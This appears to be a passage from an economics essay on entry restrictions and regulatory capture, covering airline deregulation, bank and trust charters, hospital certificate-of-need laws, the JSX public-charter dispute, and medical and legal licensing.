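Stigler had already pointed out in 1971 that there were no new trunk airlines, and this fact does not depend on the count of 79. But by Ascik's count, 86 new airlines had joined the industry since 1938, in classes that mostly kept them away from the trunk airlines' business. The "local service" airlines, which the Board admitted from the 1940s to connect smaller towns, still carried less than 10 percent of domestic traffic in 1978. One newcomer did get a major route, from New York to San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Levine reports that fares on it immediately fell by half.

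This may not amount to capture of the Board. The airlines lobbied for the law, benefited from it, and mostly opposed its repeal. But the statute directed the Board to promote the industry and to allow competition only as far as sound development required, so the Board could fairly say it was following instructions when it refused newcomers. There is a stronger case that the airlines influenced Congress in 1938. The Board later changed its mind without the airlines. The GAO noted that by 1977 the Board had concluded that this form of regulation no longer served the public interest.

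### The flights the Board could not regulate

The CAB did not control entry or fares for airlines that flew only within one state. California and Texas were large enough to support such airlines, which often flew the same types of aircraft as the trunk airlines. The 1965 fares in the table come from Borenstein and Rose, who took them from an earlier article by Levine. The 1976 fares come from Levine, and the 1977 fares come from Senator Edward Kennedy in a debate published in *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977).

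| Year | Fare outside the CAB's control | Fare under the CAB |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $11.43 | Boston–Washington, 59 miles longer: $24.65 |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $22.50 | The same trip, on an interstate ticket: $44 |
| 1977 | San Diego–San Francisco, 456 miles: $32 | Boston–Washington, 399 miles: $56 |
| 1977 | Dallas–San Antonio: $15 to $25 | The same route: $41 |

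The economist William Jordan used the California comparison to estimate that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the CAB, as Reason (1973) reported. His comparison covered only a few routes. The economist Theodore Keeler instead built a model of airline costs, which predicted the unregulated California fares to within about 3 percent. The GAO checked and extended Keeler's work, and estimated that actual fares from 1969 to 1974 exceeded those of a less regulated industry by an average of 22 to 52 percent, depending on the year. By its estimate, travellers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The GAO presented these figures as an indication of scale because they rest on assumptions about a hypothetical industry.

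The airlines objected that California was a special case, with short, busy routes and no meals to serve. Those differences explain part of the gap, but not why the same trip cost twice as much on an interstate ticket. Kennedy pointed to how the airlines used their planes. Pacific Southwest Airlines, the leading California carrier, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, carrying about 95 passengers. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same model and filled 55 percent, carrying about 67.

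A more serious limitation is that California also began to control entry in 1965, as Jefferson (1974) notes in *The Advantages of Free Market Conditions Over Economic Regulation*. The 1965 figures are therefore the best test of open entry, while the later ones compare two regulated systems, one much cheaper than the other. The CAB also set fares as well as limiting entry, so these comparisons do not show how much of the difference came from the need test alone. The two controls reinforced each other, because a high official fare would have been hard to maintain if newcomers could undercut it.

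High fares did not bring the airlines high profits. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, explains that airlines that could not compete on price competed on service instead, with newer aircraft, better meals and, above all, more frequent flights. Their planes flew emptier, and their costs rose towards the level of their fares. Low profits among incumbents are therefore poor evidence that an entry barrier is harmless, since the public can still be paying higher prices because of it.

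### What happened when the need test went

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 still required airlines to be fit, willing and able, but no longer required applicants to demonstrate a public need, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. Safety rules stayed in force under a separate agency, so Congress could remove this economic test without weakening safety requirements.

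Entry followed quickly. Borenstein and Rose count 47 new airlines by 1984, alongside 23 from the regulated era. Only seven of the new airlines were still flying in 1990, and only two when Borenstein and Rose wrote.

They measure concentration on each route with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the airlines' market shares. A route with one airline scores 1, and a route split equally between two airlines scores 0.5. The average route scored about 0.55 in 1980, fell to 0.41 in 1986, and averaged about 0.46 from 2008 to 2011. Travellers on a typical route thus kept only some of the extra competition, and the gain was never large.

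Large airlines kept some advantages of size after the need test ended. *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry* (1988) points to networks built around hub airports, frequent-flyer programmes and computer reservation systems, which helped large airlines attract passengers and seem to have made entry harder. Borenstein and Rose also blame a lenient merger policy in the 1980s. Allowing entry did not ensure that entrants would survive, and keeping a market competitive required other laws.

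The effect on fares is harder to measure than either side of the old debate expected. In 2011 fares averaged about 26 percent below the CAB's own formula, updated for costs, which would have saved travellers some $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes planes are 55 percent full, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Adjusting for this would eliminate the whole saving. The adjustment is probably too large, since fuller planes were one of the main gains the reformers had predicted. Still, inflation-adjusted fares per mile fell just as fast in the decade before 1978 as in the decade after, so a simple comparison of old and new fares is weak evidence of the reform's effect.

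### Banks

Federal control of deposit insurance worked similarly. A new bank that could not insure its deposits would struggle to attract customers, so the insurer's approval was close to a licence. A 1935 law required the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to consider, among other things, the convenience and needs of the community the bank would serve. Stigler cites Peltzman's estimate that the corporation used its power to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

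The figure depends on an estimate of how many banks would have opened without the control, which nobody could observe. It also doesn't distinguish between banks that would have survived and banks that would have failed. Thousands of American banks had failed in the early 1930s, and some of those kept out would presumably have failed too, at the expense of the insurance fund. The estimate shows that the control kept many banks out, but not how far this protected depositors rather than existing banks.

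### Hospitals and certificates of need

Most American states still apply a need test to parts of health care. A certificate-of-need law requires a provider to get the state's permission before it builds a hospital, adds certain services or buys some kinds of expensive equipment. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress pressed the other states to follow in 1974, then repealed the federal requirement in the 1980s.

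In many states a competing hospital can file comments against an application, ask for a hearing and appeal if the state approves it. Comparing the approval rates of opposed and unopposed applications can overstate the effect of this opposition, because rivals choose which applications to fight and may pick weak ones that would have failed anyway. The comparison can also understate the effect, because it leaves out every provider that expected a fight and never applied.

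Research on supply mostly finds fewer facilities in states with these laws. *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found about 30 percent fewer hospitals per person in those states, and a similar shortfall in rural hospitals. States differ in many other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole gap. Still, the rural result counts against the claim, often made by supporters, that the laws protect rural hospitals.

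Savings from certificate-of-need laws have been hard to find. In *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?*, Conover and Sloan (1998) found that long-standing laws were associated with about 5 percent less acute care spending per person, but with no significant reduction in total health spending. They found no surge in spending or building after states repealed their laws.

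The evidence on quality is more favourable to the laws, at least for complex surgery, where teams that operate often tend to get better results. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) found that, adjusting for differences between patients, older Americans who had heart bypass operations had 22 percent higher odds of death in states without a certificate-of-need law. Hospitals in those states also performed fewer of the operations on average. Pennsylvania's repeal of its law in 1996 allowed a more direct test. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, found that new heart surgery programmes shifted operations towards better surgeons, and that the benefits of the extra entry roughly equalled its costs. Spreading patients over more hospitals can therefore do harm, but it doesn't have to if the best surgeons can move to where the patients are.

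States have continued to repeal or narrow the laws. New Hampshire abolished its programme in 2016. South Carolina repealed most of its law in 2023, but delayed the repeal for hospitals until January 2027 and kept the requirement for nursing homes.

### Duplication, thin markets and cross-subsidy

Supporters of need tests argue that a second supplier sometimes adds cost without adding anything useful. Suppose a scanner costs $2 million a year to run and a town needs 2,000 scans a year. With one scanner, each scan costs $1,000, and with two it costs $2,000. If insurers reimburse whatever a hospital spends, the second hospital can buy a scanner and pass the cost on to them. Many American insurers paid this way when states first adopted certificates of need. If insurers instead pay a fixed $1,200 per scan, two hospitals that split the patients equally would each lose $800,000 a year, so the second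 has good reason to stay out unless it expects to do better than the first. The argument is therefore strongest where someone else covers the cost of excess capacity, and it weakened when Medicare, the federal programme for older people, began paying hospitals fixed amounts per case in 1983.

Regulated airlines were already flying half-empty planes, while unregulated airlines in California were flying fuller ones. This undercut American Airlines president Albert Casey's warning in the Kennedy debate that free competition would burn at least a billion extra gallons of fuel in its first year.

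The airlines' other main defence was cross-subsidy. They argued that profits on busy routes paid for service to small towns, which would lose that service if newcomers took the busy routes. The argument had some basis. Borenstein and Rose describe how the CAB awarded lucrative routes to weaker airlines and used these awards to reward service on less profitable routes. But when Kennedy's committee sent analysts to examine several airlines' books, they found no significant cross-subsidy. Levine adds that the Board had let trunk airlines drop almost any town they wished since the mid-1960s, and that after some early withdrawals the airlines mostly stayed because the towns were profitable. Small commuter airlines, which the Board exempted from the need test, already provided most of the service to small towns without a subsidy.

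Some places would still have lost their flights in an open market. For them, Congress replaced the hidden subsidy with an explicit one that pays airlines directly to serve small communities. People could then see what the service cost, and other airlines could compete to provide it. Congress meant to end the programme in the 1980s, but Borenstein and Rose found it still running in 2013.

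## Disputes over which activities need the full licence

Since 1978 American airlines have not had to prove that the public needs them, but they still have to meet safety rules, which are stricter for some kinds of flight than for others. Banking law similarly sets different requirements for full-service banks and narrower ones. Where regulators offer a lighter licence, entrants design businesses that qualify for it. Incumbents who hold the full licence then ask the regulator to change the rules so that the entrants need one too.

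Suppose a law requires a full licence, costing $5 million a year, from any AI developer that sells its model directly to the public. A developer that sells through a separate reseller only has to register. Firm C finds a reseller and saves $15 million, half its revenue, over 36 months. Firm A, which has paid for the full licence, asks the legislature to require one from developers that use resellers too. Firm A has a commercial motive, but it may still be right, because selling through a reseller does not make a dangerous model safer. Firm A could also set up a subsidiary that uses a reseller, so registration would not necessarily remain an option used only by small firms entering the market.

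### The rules for scheduled airlines and public charters

In the United States, scheduled airlines fly under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which has the strictest operating rules. Part 135 covers smaller commuter and on-demand operators. Part 380 governs public charters, in which one company sells the seats and another may fly the plane.

Scheduled flights in planes with ten or more seats normally come under Part 121. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, excludes public charters from its definition of a scheduled operation, according to the law firm Eckert Seamans' note *DOT AND FAA CONSIDER PART 380 DEFINITIONAL RULEMAKING* (2025). A public charter with up to 30 seats can therefore publish a timetable, sell individual tickets and still fly under Part 135.

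| | Scheduled airline, Part 121 | Public charter with up to 30 seats, Part 135 |
|---|---|---|
| First officer's flying experience | 1,500 hours, less for some military and university training | No minimum number of hours in Part 135 |
| Compulsory retirement age for pilots | 65 | None |
| Airports | Approved airports only | Many smaller airports as well |
| Passenger screening | Standard federal checkpoint | No standard checkpoint required |

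FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, gives 1,200 hours as the minimum for a Part 135 captain. That is the general minimum, but captains of passenger jets need the full airline certificate under either set of rules. For the jets in this dispute, the 1,500-hour rule therefore mainly affects first officers, who need only a commercial licence under Part 135. That licence usually takes about 250 hours.

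Congress ordered the stricter standard for first officers after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. Both pilots had well over 1,500 flight hours, so the accident is poor evidence for a 1,500-hour minimum. The rule may still improve safety, but it makes pilots scarcer and more expensive, which gives airlines a reason to look for flights it doesn't cover.

### JSX and SkyWest Charter

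JSX, a Dallas company, flies 30-seat Embraer jets from private terminals, where passengers can arrive less than half an hour before departure. Operators had used Part 380 for about 45 years when the dispute broke out. According to AIN (2023), an aviation news service, an application by SkyWest Charter triggered the dispute, although JSX became the main target.

SkyWest Charter is an affiliate of SkyWest, the largest American regional airline. As an air taxi it could fly no more than four times a week on any route, and in July 2022 it applied for authority to fly more often. It planned to use CRJ-200 jets with 30 seats instead of the usual 50. Cranky Flier's *SkyWest Charter Finally Gets Approved*, a post on an airline blog, traces the plan to the pilot shortage after the pandemic, when large airlines were hiring pilots away from regional airlines.

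American Airlines, Southwest and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, asked the FAA to close what they called a loophole. They argued that passengers on what is in effect a scheduled flight deserve the same protection whatever the law calls it. ALPA also opposed SkyWest Charter's application, warning that airlines under Part 121 would be undercut and might have to move their own flights to the lighter rules, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2025), which settled the application. This argument is about competition, but it is also a reasonable safety concern, since a cheaper standard can spread well beyond the first firm to use it.

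Flying's *FAA Moves to Restrict Public Charter Flights* reports that JSX, in its comments to the FAA, called the proposed change "a lobbying-inspired, targeted regulatory barrier to entry". JSX pointed to its safety record and said that some of its practices exceeded the FAA's requirements. SkyWest Charter noted that ALPA had not objected when another company applied to fly planes with 13 to 16 seats under the same rules, and said this was because that company hardly affected the union's members. ALPA answered that SkyWest Charter, unlike the other company, would replace flights already operating under Part 121. That difference explains why the union objected to SkyWest Charter and not the other company, but it does not make the other company's smaller planes any safer.

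United and JetBlue, which have both invested in JSX, supported public charters, while American and Southwest, which have large operations in JSX's home city of Dallas, opposed them. Each airline's position matched its commercial interest, so none of these positions is a reliable guide to the risk. The union that represents FAA safety inspectors, which was less self-interested, also objected, saying the agency had neither the staff nor the guidance to oversee frequent flights of this kind under Part 135. Its members might gain from more hiring, but they were not competing for passengers.

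### What the regulators decided

The FAA acted because scheduled public charters were expanding rapidly. Its *Notice of Intent to Consider Revisions to the Regulatory Definitions* (2023) said this growth posed an increased risk "if left unchecked". The agency received about 60,000 comments, many of them prompted by a JSX campaign among its customers. In June 2024, it announced that it would propose removing the exception and convene a panel to study whether scheduled flights with 10 to 30 seats could have a new category of their own under Part 135 (FAA, 2024). JSX welcomed the plan for a panel, which could have led to rules designed for the risks of these flights instead of forcing them into one of two existing categories.

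The Department of Transportation, which decides whether an airline is fit to operate, considered SkyWest Charter's application separately. It approved the application on 29 August 2025, more than three years after SkyWest Charter filed it. The department reasoned that the existing rules allowed the flights, that the FAA knew of no reason to refuse, and that no objector had presented "empirical data" showing such flights to be unsafe. It left any general change to the rules for another proceeding.

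To pass the financial part of the fitness test, an applicant must show that it can cover its remaining start-up costs and three months of normal operation, so the amount required is roughly proportional to the size of the planned operation. SkyWest Charter forecast $10.3 million in start-up costs and $204.5 million in first-year expenses, so it needed about $61 million, not counting any existing shortfall in working capital. The department does not ask whether the applicant has judged demand correctly, which is a break from the old need test.

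SkyWest Charter had promised to go beyond Part 135. Both pilots on each flight would hold the full airline certificate, and the company would follow the airlines' rest rules and use only airports with standard security checkpoints. ALPA and two members of Congress asked the department to make these promises binding, but the department asked only that they be described in a report after the first year. The department missed an opportunity, because binding promises would have answered much of the safety objection and burdened the company little if it meant to keep them.

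In September 2025 the government's agenda listed the wider rule as a "long-term" action, meaning that the government expected no progress for at least 12 months. The agenda now also placed the rule under a presidential order requiring agencies to identify ten rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, according to a FlightGlobal article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *Trump Administration signals “DOOR IS OPEN” for Part Charters*.

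The flights continued through 2026. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *CHARTER REPORT* (2026) lists about 14,000 flights that Contour, another operator of 30-seat jets, planned for April to September, and one company's 30-seat programme that runs until April 2027. It lists SkyWest Charter only as an air taxi with 120 planned flights, so SkyWest Charter had apparently not begun to use its new authority when the programme for those flights was filed. By November 2026, according to ch-aviation's *US’s JSX buys New Pacific Airlines, mulls restart*, JSX had bought an airline that used to fly Boeing 757s, which are far too large to operate under the lighter rules.

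### What a new bank has to show

A group that wants to open a full-service national bank needs approval from at least two federal agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) grants the charter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures the deposits. A company that will own the bank usually needs the Federal Reserve's approval as well. The applicants must show:

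1. Enough capital for the planned business. The FDIC normally expects capital of at least 8 percent of assets throughout the first three years, so a bank that plans to reach $500 million in assets by then needs at least $40 million left after its early losses.
2. A business plan covering at least three years, with a reasonable prospect of profit.
3. Directors and managers with relevant experience and good character.
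4. An acceptable risk to the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC also still considers the convenience and needs of the community.

A national trust bank also gets its charter from the OCC. It must satisfy the agency about its business plan, managers and capital, and the OCC sets the capital requirement case by case. Such banks traditionally look after other people's property, for example by managing investments for a family or a pension fund. They have to stay out of ordinary deposit-taking, but a trust bank with no insured deposits does not need the FDIC's approval, and its parent can usually avoid Federal Reserve supervision as a bank holding company.

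That trade is reasonable as long as the business stays narrow. A bank that only holds assets for their owners should not expose them to losses on loans, though it can still lose the assets through theft, fraud or poor security. The dispute is over how far a trust bank can expand its activities before its customers face a full-service bank's risks without the same protection.

### The rush for trust charters

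Most of the recent applicants deal in digital assets. Several issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens backed by reserves and meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A national charter would give them one federal supervisor in place of many state licences, and a federal stablecoin law passed in July 2025 made a charter more attractive.

The published counts measure different things. In a December 2025 speech, Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said the agency had received 14 applications for new banks that year, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. That figure was not limited to trust banks. A few days later the OCC conditionally approved five trust charters, listed by TCM Bank. Two were for new banks, Ripple National Trust Bank and First National Digital Currency Bank. The other three were for BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, which were converting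 from state trust companies and would normally be left out of a count of new banks.

More approvals followed in 2026. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, received conditional approval in April, and World Liberty Financial did in August (Lucy, 2026, *Trump-linked crypto firm gets OCC nod for trust bank charter*). Bastion, Agora and Catena Labs followed in September, bringing the total to ten (Lucy, 2026, *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank charters*). That total already includes Circle, a stablecoin issuer that applied under the name First National Digital Currency Bank and has since received final approval (Lucy, 2026, *Circle is granted a trust bank charter from the OCC*).

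Sanneh (2026) reports the largest published figure, 21 charters granted "in recent years", in *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*. That count covers a longer period and more firms than the ten named here. A bank with conditional approval cannot open until it meets the OCC's conditions.

In July 2026 the OCC returned a charter application from Zerohash, a digital asset company, without deciding it (Lucy, 2026, *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC*). The company planned to file again.

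### The banks' objections and the OCC's answer

The most persistent objector is the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association for small banks, which sees a risk in letting trust banks combine certain services. A trust bank might manage a stablecoin's reserves, keep them in an account at the Federal Reserve, and offer customers a dollar product that works like a bank account. Each step may be lawful alone, but American Banker's *ICBA urges OCC to halt Kraken parent's trust charter bid* reports the association's view that together they reproduce a bank without a bank's rules. ICBA has also estimated that its members could lose $1.3 trillion in deposits and cut lending by $850 billion. However, ICBA has a stake in the dispute, and the public does not necessarily lose when deposits leave small banks.

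ICBA also argues that the OCC lacks the legal power to grant these charters. The OCC relies partly on Interpretive Letter 1176, which Gould wrote in 2021, before he became head of the agency. ICBA says the letter wrongly lets trust banks do substantial non-fiduciary business, in which they have no duty to put the customer's interests first. Holding assets for safekeeping is often non-fiduciary. In February 2026 the OCC finalised a rule that dropped the term "fiduciary activities" from its chartering regulation. *OCC Errs in Final Trust Charter Rule*, a statement from CSBS, the association of state bank regulators, complained that the OCC had issued the rule only 16 days after comments closed and had barely considered the consequences.

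State regulators' objection carries some weight because they don't compete with trust banks for customers. However, they lose authority when a state trust company converts to a national charter, as three of the five companies approved in December 2025 were doing.

Gould answers that he can create a level playing field only for firms that enter the federal system. If a firm meets the statutory tests, he argues, the OCC should admit and supervise it. This is a good argument for supervising these firms, but it doesn't settle which rules should apply to them after admission. A federally supervised firm can still have lighter obligations than a competitor that sells much the same service.

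In October 2026 ICBA sued the OCC (Williams 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). Sanneh notes that ICBA's task is easier now that the Supreme Court has ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A ruling against the OCC could undermine all 21 charters. But the case is about what the statute permits, so the court could decide it without determining whether the new banks are dangerous.

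In this dispute many of the incumbents are small and several of the entrants are large. ICBA opposed an application from Bridge, a stablecoin company owned by the payments company Stripe, and asked the OCC to suspend or rescind Coinbase's approval. Large incumbents have objected too. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents about 40 of the biggest lenders, considered a lawsuit of its own, according to PYMNTS. A stricter boundary would protect community banks from Stripe, and Stigler's small oil refiners used regulation in a similar way to hold their place against larger rivals. But a stricter boundary would also protect JPMorgan Chase from a start-up such as Catena Labs. The size of the firms on each side is therefore weak evidence of whether the boundary matches the risk.

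### Whether either dispute shows capture

Neither dispute so far meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof that an industry deliberately turned policy away from the public interest.

In aviation, the FAA moved towards the position of American, Southwest and ALPA when it announced plans to end the exception. But it never put the change into force, and the growth of public charters would have given even a neutral regulator a reason to review them. The later retreat favoured JSX, whose lobbyist had asked the FAA in April 2025 to drop the rule. If that lobbying weakened a rule the public needed, it would be a case of corrosive capture. The administration was also holding back new rules across the government, so the FAA might well have stopped without JSX's lobbying. Internal records of why the FAA changed course could help separate the two explanations.

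The safety question is harder to answer than the department's remark about missing data suggests. At its planned 2026 pace, Contour would make about 28,000 flights a year. After ten years without a fatal accident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 95,000 flights, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Scheduled American airlines generally make millions of flights between fatal accidents. A clean record in such a small sector therefore cannot show that the lighter rules are as safe, and the objectors could hardly have produced accident figures showing that they are less safe. Better evidence would have to come from comparing more frequent events, such as unstable landings, pilot errors in training and inspectors' findings, across similar aircraft under both sets of rules.

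In banking, the incumbents have mostly failed to get what they asked for, and policy has moved towards the entrants. Gould's 2021 letter shows that he held his view of the law years before most of these applications arrived. This makes it less likely that the recent applicants influenced it, although it does not rule out earlier influence.

World Liberty Financial's case involves a serious conflict of interest, because members of President Trump's family co-founded the firm and the president appoints the head of the OCC. A test that ignores an applicant's size must also ignore its connections. Approval alone does not prove favouritism, since the OCC approved similar firms without that connection. The evidence still needed is how long each application took, what conditions the OCC attached, what its examiners recommended and whom its officials met. A fair comparison would also have to include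 withdrawn and returned applications such as Zerohash's. Even then, it could miss a favour done for a single firm, because there are only a few dozen cases.

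## Medicine: accreditation and examinations run by the profession itself

Doctors run much of their entry test themselves, through private bodies that accredit medical schools, write the examination and approve the hospitals where graduates train. American airlines and banks, by contrast, have to persuade a government agency to keep rivals out. The medical test is also easy to enforce, because a pharmacist can refuse an unlicensed person's prescription and a hospital can refuse to hire her. Stigler noted that some occupations, such as domestic service, can hardly restrict entry because nobody could enforce the restriction.

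### From medical school to a licence

| Step | What the applicant needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school | A degree from an accredited programme | The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) for the MD degree; a commission of the American Osteopathic Association for the equivalent DO degree |
| National examination | A pass in every part | The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners, a private non-profit; a separate osteopathic board for most DO students |
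| Residency | One to three years of hospital training, depending on the state and the applicant's school | The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education accredits programmes; hospitals choose the residents; Medicare supplies much of the money |
| State licence | Proof of the earlier steps and of good character | A state medical board, usually with a majority of doctors |

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) is the only federally recognised accreditor of MD programmes, according to The Center Square's *National medical school accreditor drops remaining DEI requirements*. Its sponsors are the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Executive order takes aim at diversity requirements for medical school accreditation*. Both have members who could lose from easier entry. The AMA represents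 doctors, who will compete with new graduates for patients. The AAMC represents teaching hospitals and medical schools, and its member schools compete with new schools for students and teachers.

The steps to a medical licence come in sequence, so a shortage of places at one of them limits the supply of doctors, even though no single body in the table decides how many the country will have. A graduate with excellent examination results but no residency normally cannot get a licence.

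### How doctors gained control of the schools

In the nineteenth century almost anyone could open an American medical school, and many owners ran theirs for the fees. In 1904 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Medical Education, which inspected and rated the schools. Professional etiquette discouraged doctors from attacking one another in public, so the council asked the Carnegie Foundation, a philanthropic body, to carry out a separate survey. The foundation hired Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training.

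Flexner visited all 155 schools in the United States and Canada, often with the council's secretary, and published his report in 1910. He described schools with no working laboratories and schools that admitted students who had not finished high school. He wanted to cut the number of American schools to 31. State boards enforced such judgements by refusing to examine graduates of schools that the council rated poorly.

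Andrew Beck, writing in JAMA in 2004, counted 160 medical schools with more than 28,000 students in 1904, and 85 with about 13,800 students in 1920. Flexner's report was only one cause of this decline. About 30 schools had disappeared before it came out, partly because states had begun to demand laboratories and longer courses that small commercial schools could not afford.

The evidence that the profession meant to influence the outcome is unusually good. The council's minutes from December 1908 record that the foundation's president agreed to rely heavily on the council's inspections but to mention it no more than any other source, to avoid claims of partiality. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires proof that policy moved away from the public interest, which is harder to show. Many of the closed schools were dangerous, and a patient in 1910 had little way of knowing which doctors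 had attended them.

The closures harmed some groups far more than others. Longer and more expensive training excluded students who had to work. Of seven medical schools for Black students, Flexner recommended keeping two, Howard and Meharry, and the other five had closed by 1923. Most other schools admitted few Black applicants or none. Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the five could have trained about 35,000 more doctors by 2019. Their projection assumes that the schools would have survived and grown, which is uncertain because they had so little money. Even a fraction of that number would have mattered to patients whom white doctors often refused to treat. In October 2026 the newest historically Black medical school, at Xavier University in New Orleans, won preliminary accreditation from the LCME, according to *Xavier medical schools earns preliminary accreditation*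 (Greenstein, 2026).

### Training places

Residency places now probably limit the number of doctors more than medical school places do. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each existing teaching hospital at roughly the 1996 level. Earlier that year the AMA, the AAMC and other medical groups had warned of a coming surplus of doctors and called for fewer residents. Congress also wanted to save money, so the groups may not have caused the cap.

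The same groups now want more training places. *Public Statements*, from the osteopathic colleges' association (AACOM), for example, lists a September 2025 statement supporting 14,000 new residency positions. Medical schools need residencies for their graduates, and teaching hospitals benefit from subsidised staff. A profession's interest in limiting entry therefore depends on who speaks for it and who pays for the training.

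### Pass marks

If examiners protect incumbents, they should fail a larger share of applicants when more people apply. In 1974, the economist Alex Maurizi looked for this pattern in a range of licensed occupations and found that pass rates tended to fall as the number of applicants rose. But pass rates can also fall because the additional applicants are less prepared, even if the standard stays the same. Suppose 700 of the usual 1,000 candidates pass each year. If 500 less-prepared candidates also take the examination one year and 200 of them pass, the pass rate drops from 70 to 60 percent.

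In *The Impact of Potential Labor Supply on Licensing Exam Difficulty*, Pagliero (2013) dealt with this problem by studying the difficulty of the examination itself. He used American bar examinations because their difficulty varies widely between states and over time. His results suggest that more would-be entrants lead to harder examinations as well as lower pass rates. This is better evidence than Maurizi's, but it does not show why examiners raise the standard. They might believe that the new applicants are weaker.

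Pass marks can have a large effect on supply. ABA Journal's *How could alternative licensure alter lawyer labor supply?* reports estimates by law professor Kyle Rozema, based on the years 1980 to 2019. He estimates that the supply of lawyers would rise by 8 percent if every state adopted the most lenient examination policies, rise by 16 percent if there were no bar examination, and fall by 14 percent if every state adopted the strictest policies.

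Researchers disagree about whether a higher pass mark protects clients. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) found that California lawyers' examination scores were significantly related to how likely they were to face discipline during their careers. They concluded that a lower pass mark would probably increase malpractice and misconduct. *Examining the California Cut Score* compared discipline across 48 jurisdictions and found no greater public protection in those with high pass marks.

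Both results can be right. States differ in how strictly they discipline lawyers, which could hide a real effect in the comparison of 48 jurisdictions but not in a comparison of individuals within one state. But a link between scores and discipline does not by itself justify a high passing mark. If a lower mark admitted 1,000 more lawyers and 3 percent of them later faced discipline, the higher mark would exclude 970 acceptable lawyers to keep out 30 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 30 would do and how many people would go without a lawyer.

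Examiners in medicine have less scope to do what Pagliero describes, because the pass mark is national and a state board cannot easily raise it when local competition increases. Roughly nine in ten graduates of American MD programmes pass each part of the examination at the first attempt. For these graduates, the number of school and residency places restricts entry more than the examination does.

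### Doctors trained abroad

Rules on foreign training can exclude people who are already qualified. The mass migration of Soviet Jews to Israel, which began in late 1989, gave economists something close to an experiment on such rules. *Doctors without Borders?* (Kugler and Sauer, 2005) uses the way Israel assigned immigrant doctors to retraining. Those with long experience, at first 20 years or more, could qualify by working under observation for about six months, while the others had to pass an examination. The rule changed a doctor's chance of getting a licence for reasons largely separate from talent. The paper compares doctors on the two tracks, allowing for the direct effect of experience on pay, to estimate how much the licence itself was worth.

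They found that a licence raised earnings greatly, and by more than a simple comparison of licensed and unlicensed doctors suggested. Doctors who gained a licence had, on average, lower earning power, a pattern economists call negative selection. The reason is what a doctor gives up while she requalifies.

A stricter licensing requirement can lower the quality of the people who meet it. Suppose that two immigrant doctors each have 12 working years left, requalifying takes two years without pay, and licensed doctors earn $80,000 a year. The abler doctor can earn $70,000 a year in drug research, or $840,000 in total, but would earn only $800,000 in ten years as a doctor, so she does not requalify. The other doctor can earn only $25,000 a year elsewhere, so he does. If requalifying took one year, the abler doctor would earn $880,000 by returning to medicine and would requalify too.

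The Israeli evidence for lower quality is indirect, because it comes from earnings and a model, not from patients' health. An earlier version, *Doctors Without Borders* (Kugler and Sauer, 2002), concluded that restricted entry raised licensed doctors' pay by far more than lower quality reduced it. *Lowering the Bar to Raise the Bar* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2013) describes the same mechanism for lawyers, using Japan's relaxation of its bar examination between 1992 and 2011. An easier examination can attract able people who would not have spent years preparing for the old one.

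Recognition can also change while the training stays the same. The LCME stopped accrediting Canadian schools, and anyone who graduates from one on or after 1 July 2025 counts as an international graduate when applying for an American residency, according to AFMC, the association of Canada's medical faculties.

Most American states have traditionally required foreign doctors to repeat residency, even after years of specialist practice. Tennessee passed a law in 2023 that lets some of them work under a provisional licence and move to a full one after two years. More than a dozen states, including Florida, Virginia, Massachusetts and Texas, have since passed similar laws. Applicants usually still have to pass the national examination and find an employer to sponsor them. Tennessee's original law required the employer to run an accredited residency programme, which favoured large teaching hospitals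 over the small clinics that may need doctors most. A doctor with a state licence may still lack the specialty certificate that many hospitals and insurers want.

Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) compared older Medicare patients admitted to American hospitals. After adjustment, 11.2 percent of those treated by foreign medical graduates died within 30 days, against 11.6 percent of those treated by American graduates. This evidence on safety is encouraging but does not fully apply to the new laws, because they let some doctors skip an American residency, which the foreign graduates in the study had generally completed.

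### What nurses may do

A profession can also protect its income by limiting what neighbouring occupations may do. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat common conditions. Some American states let them practise and prescribe independently, while others require a doctor's supervision.

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) compared states as their rules on nurse practitioners changed. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and worked fewer hours, while doctors earned more and worked longer. Using insurance claims, the study found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3 to 16 percent. It found no corresponding change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

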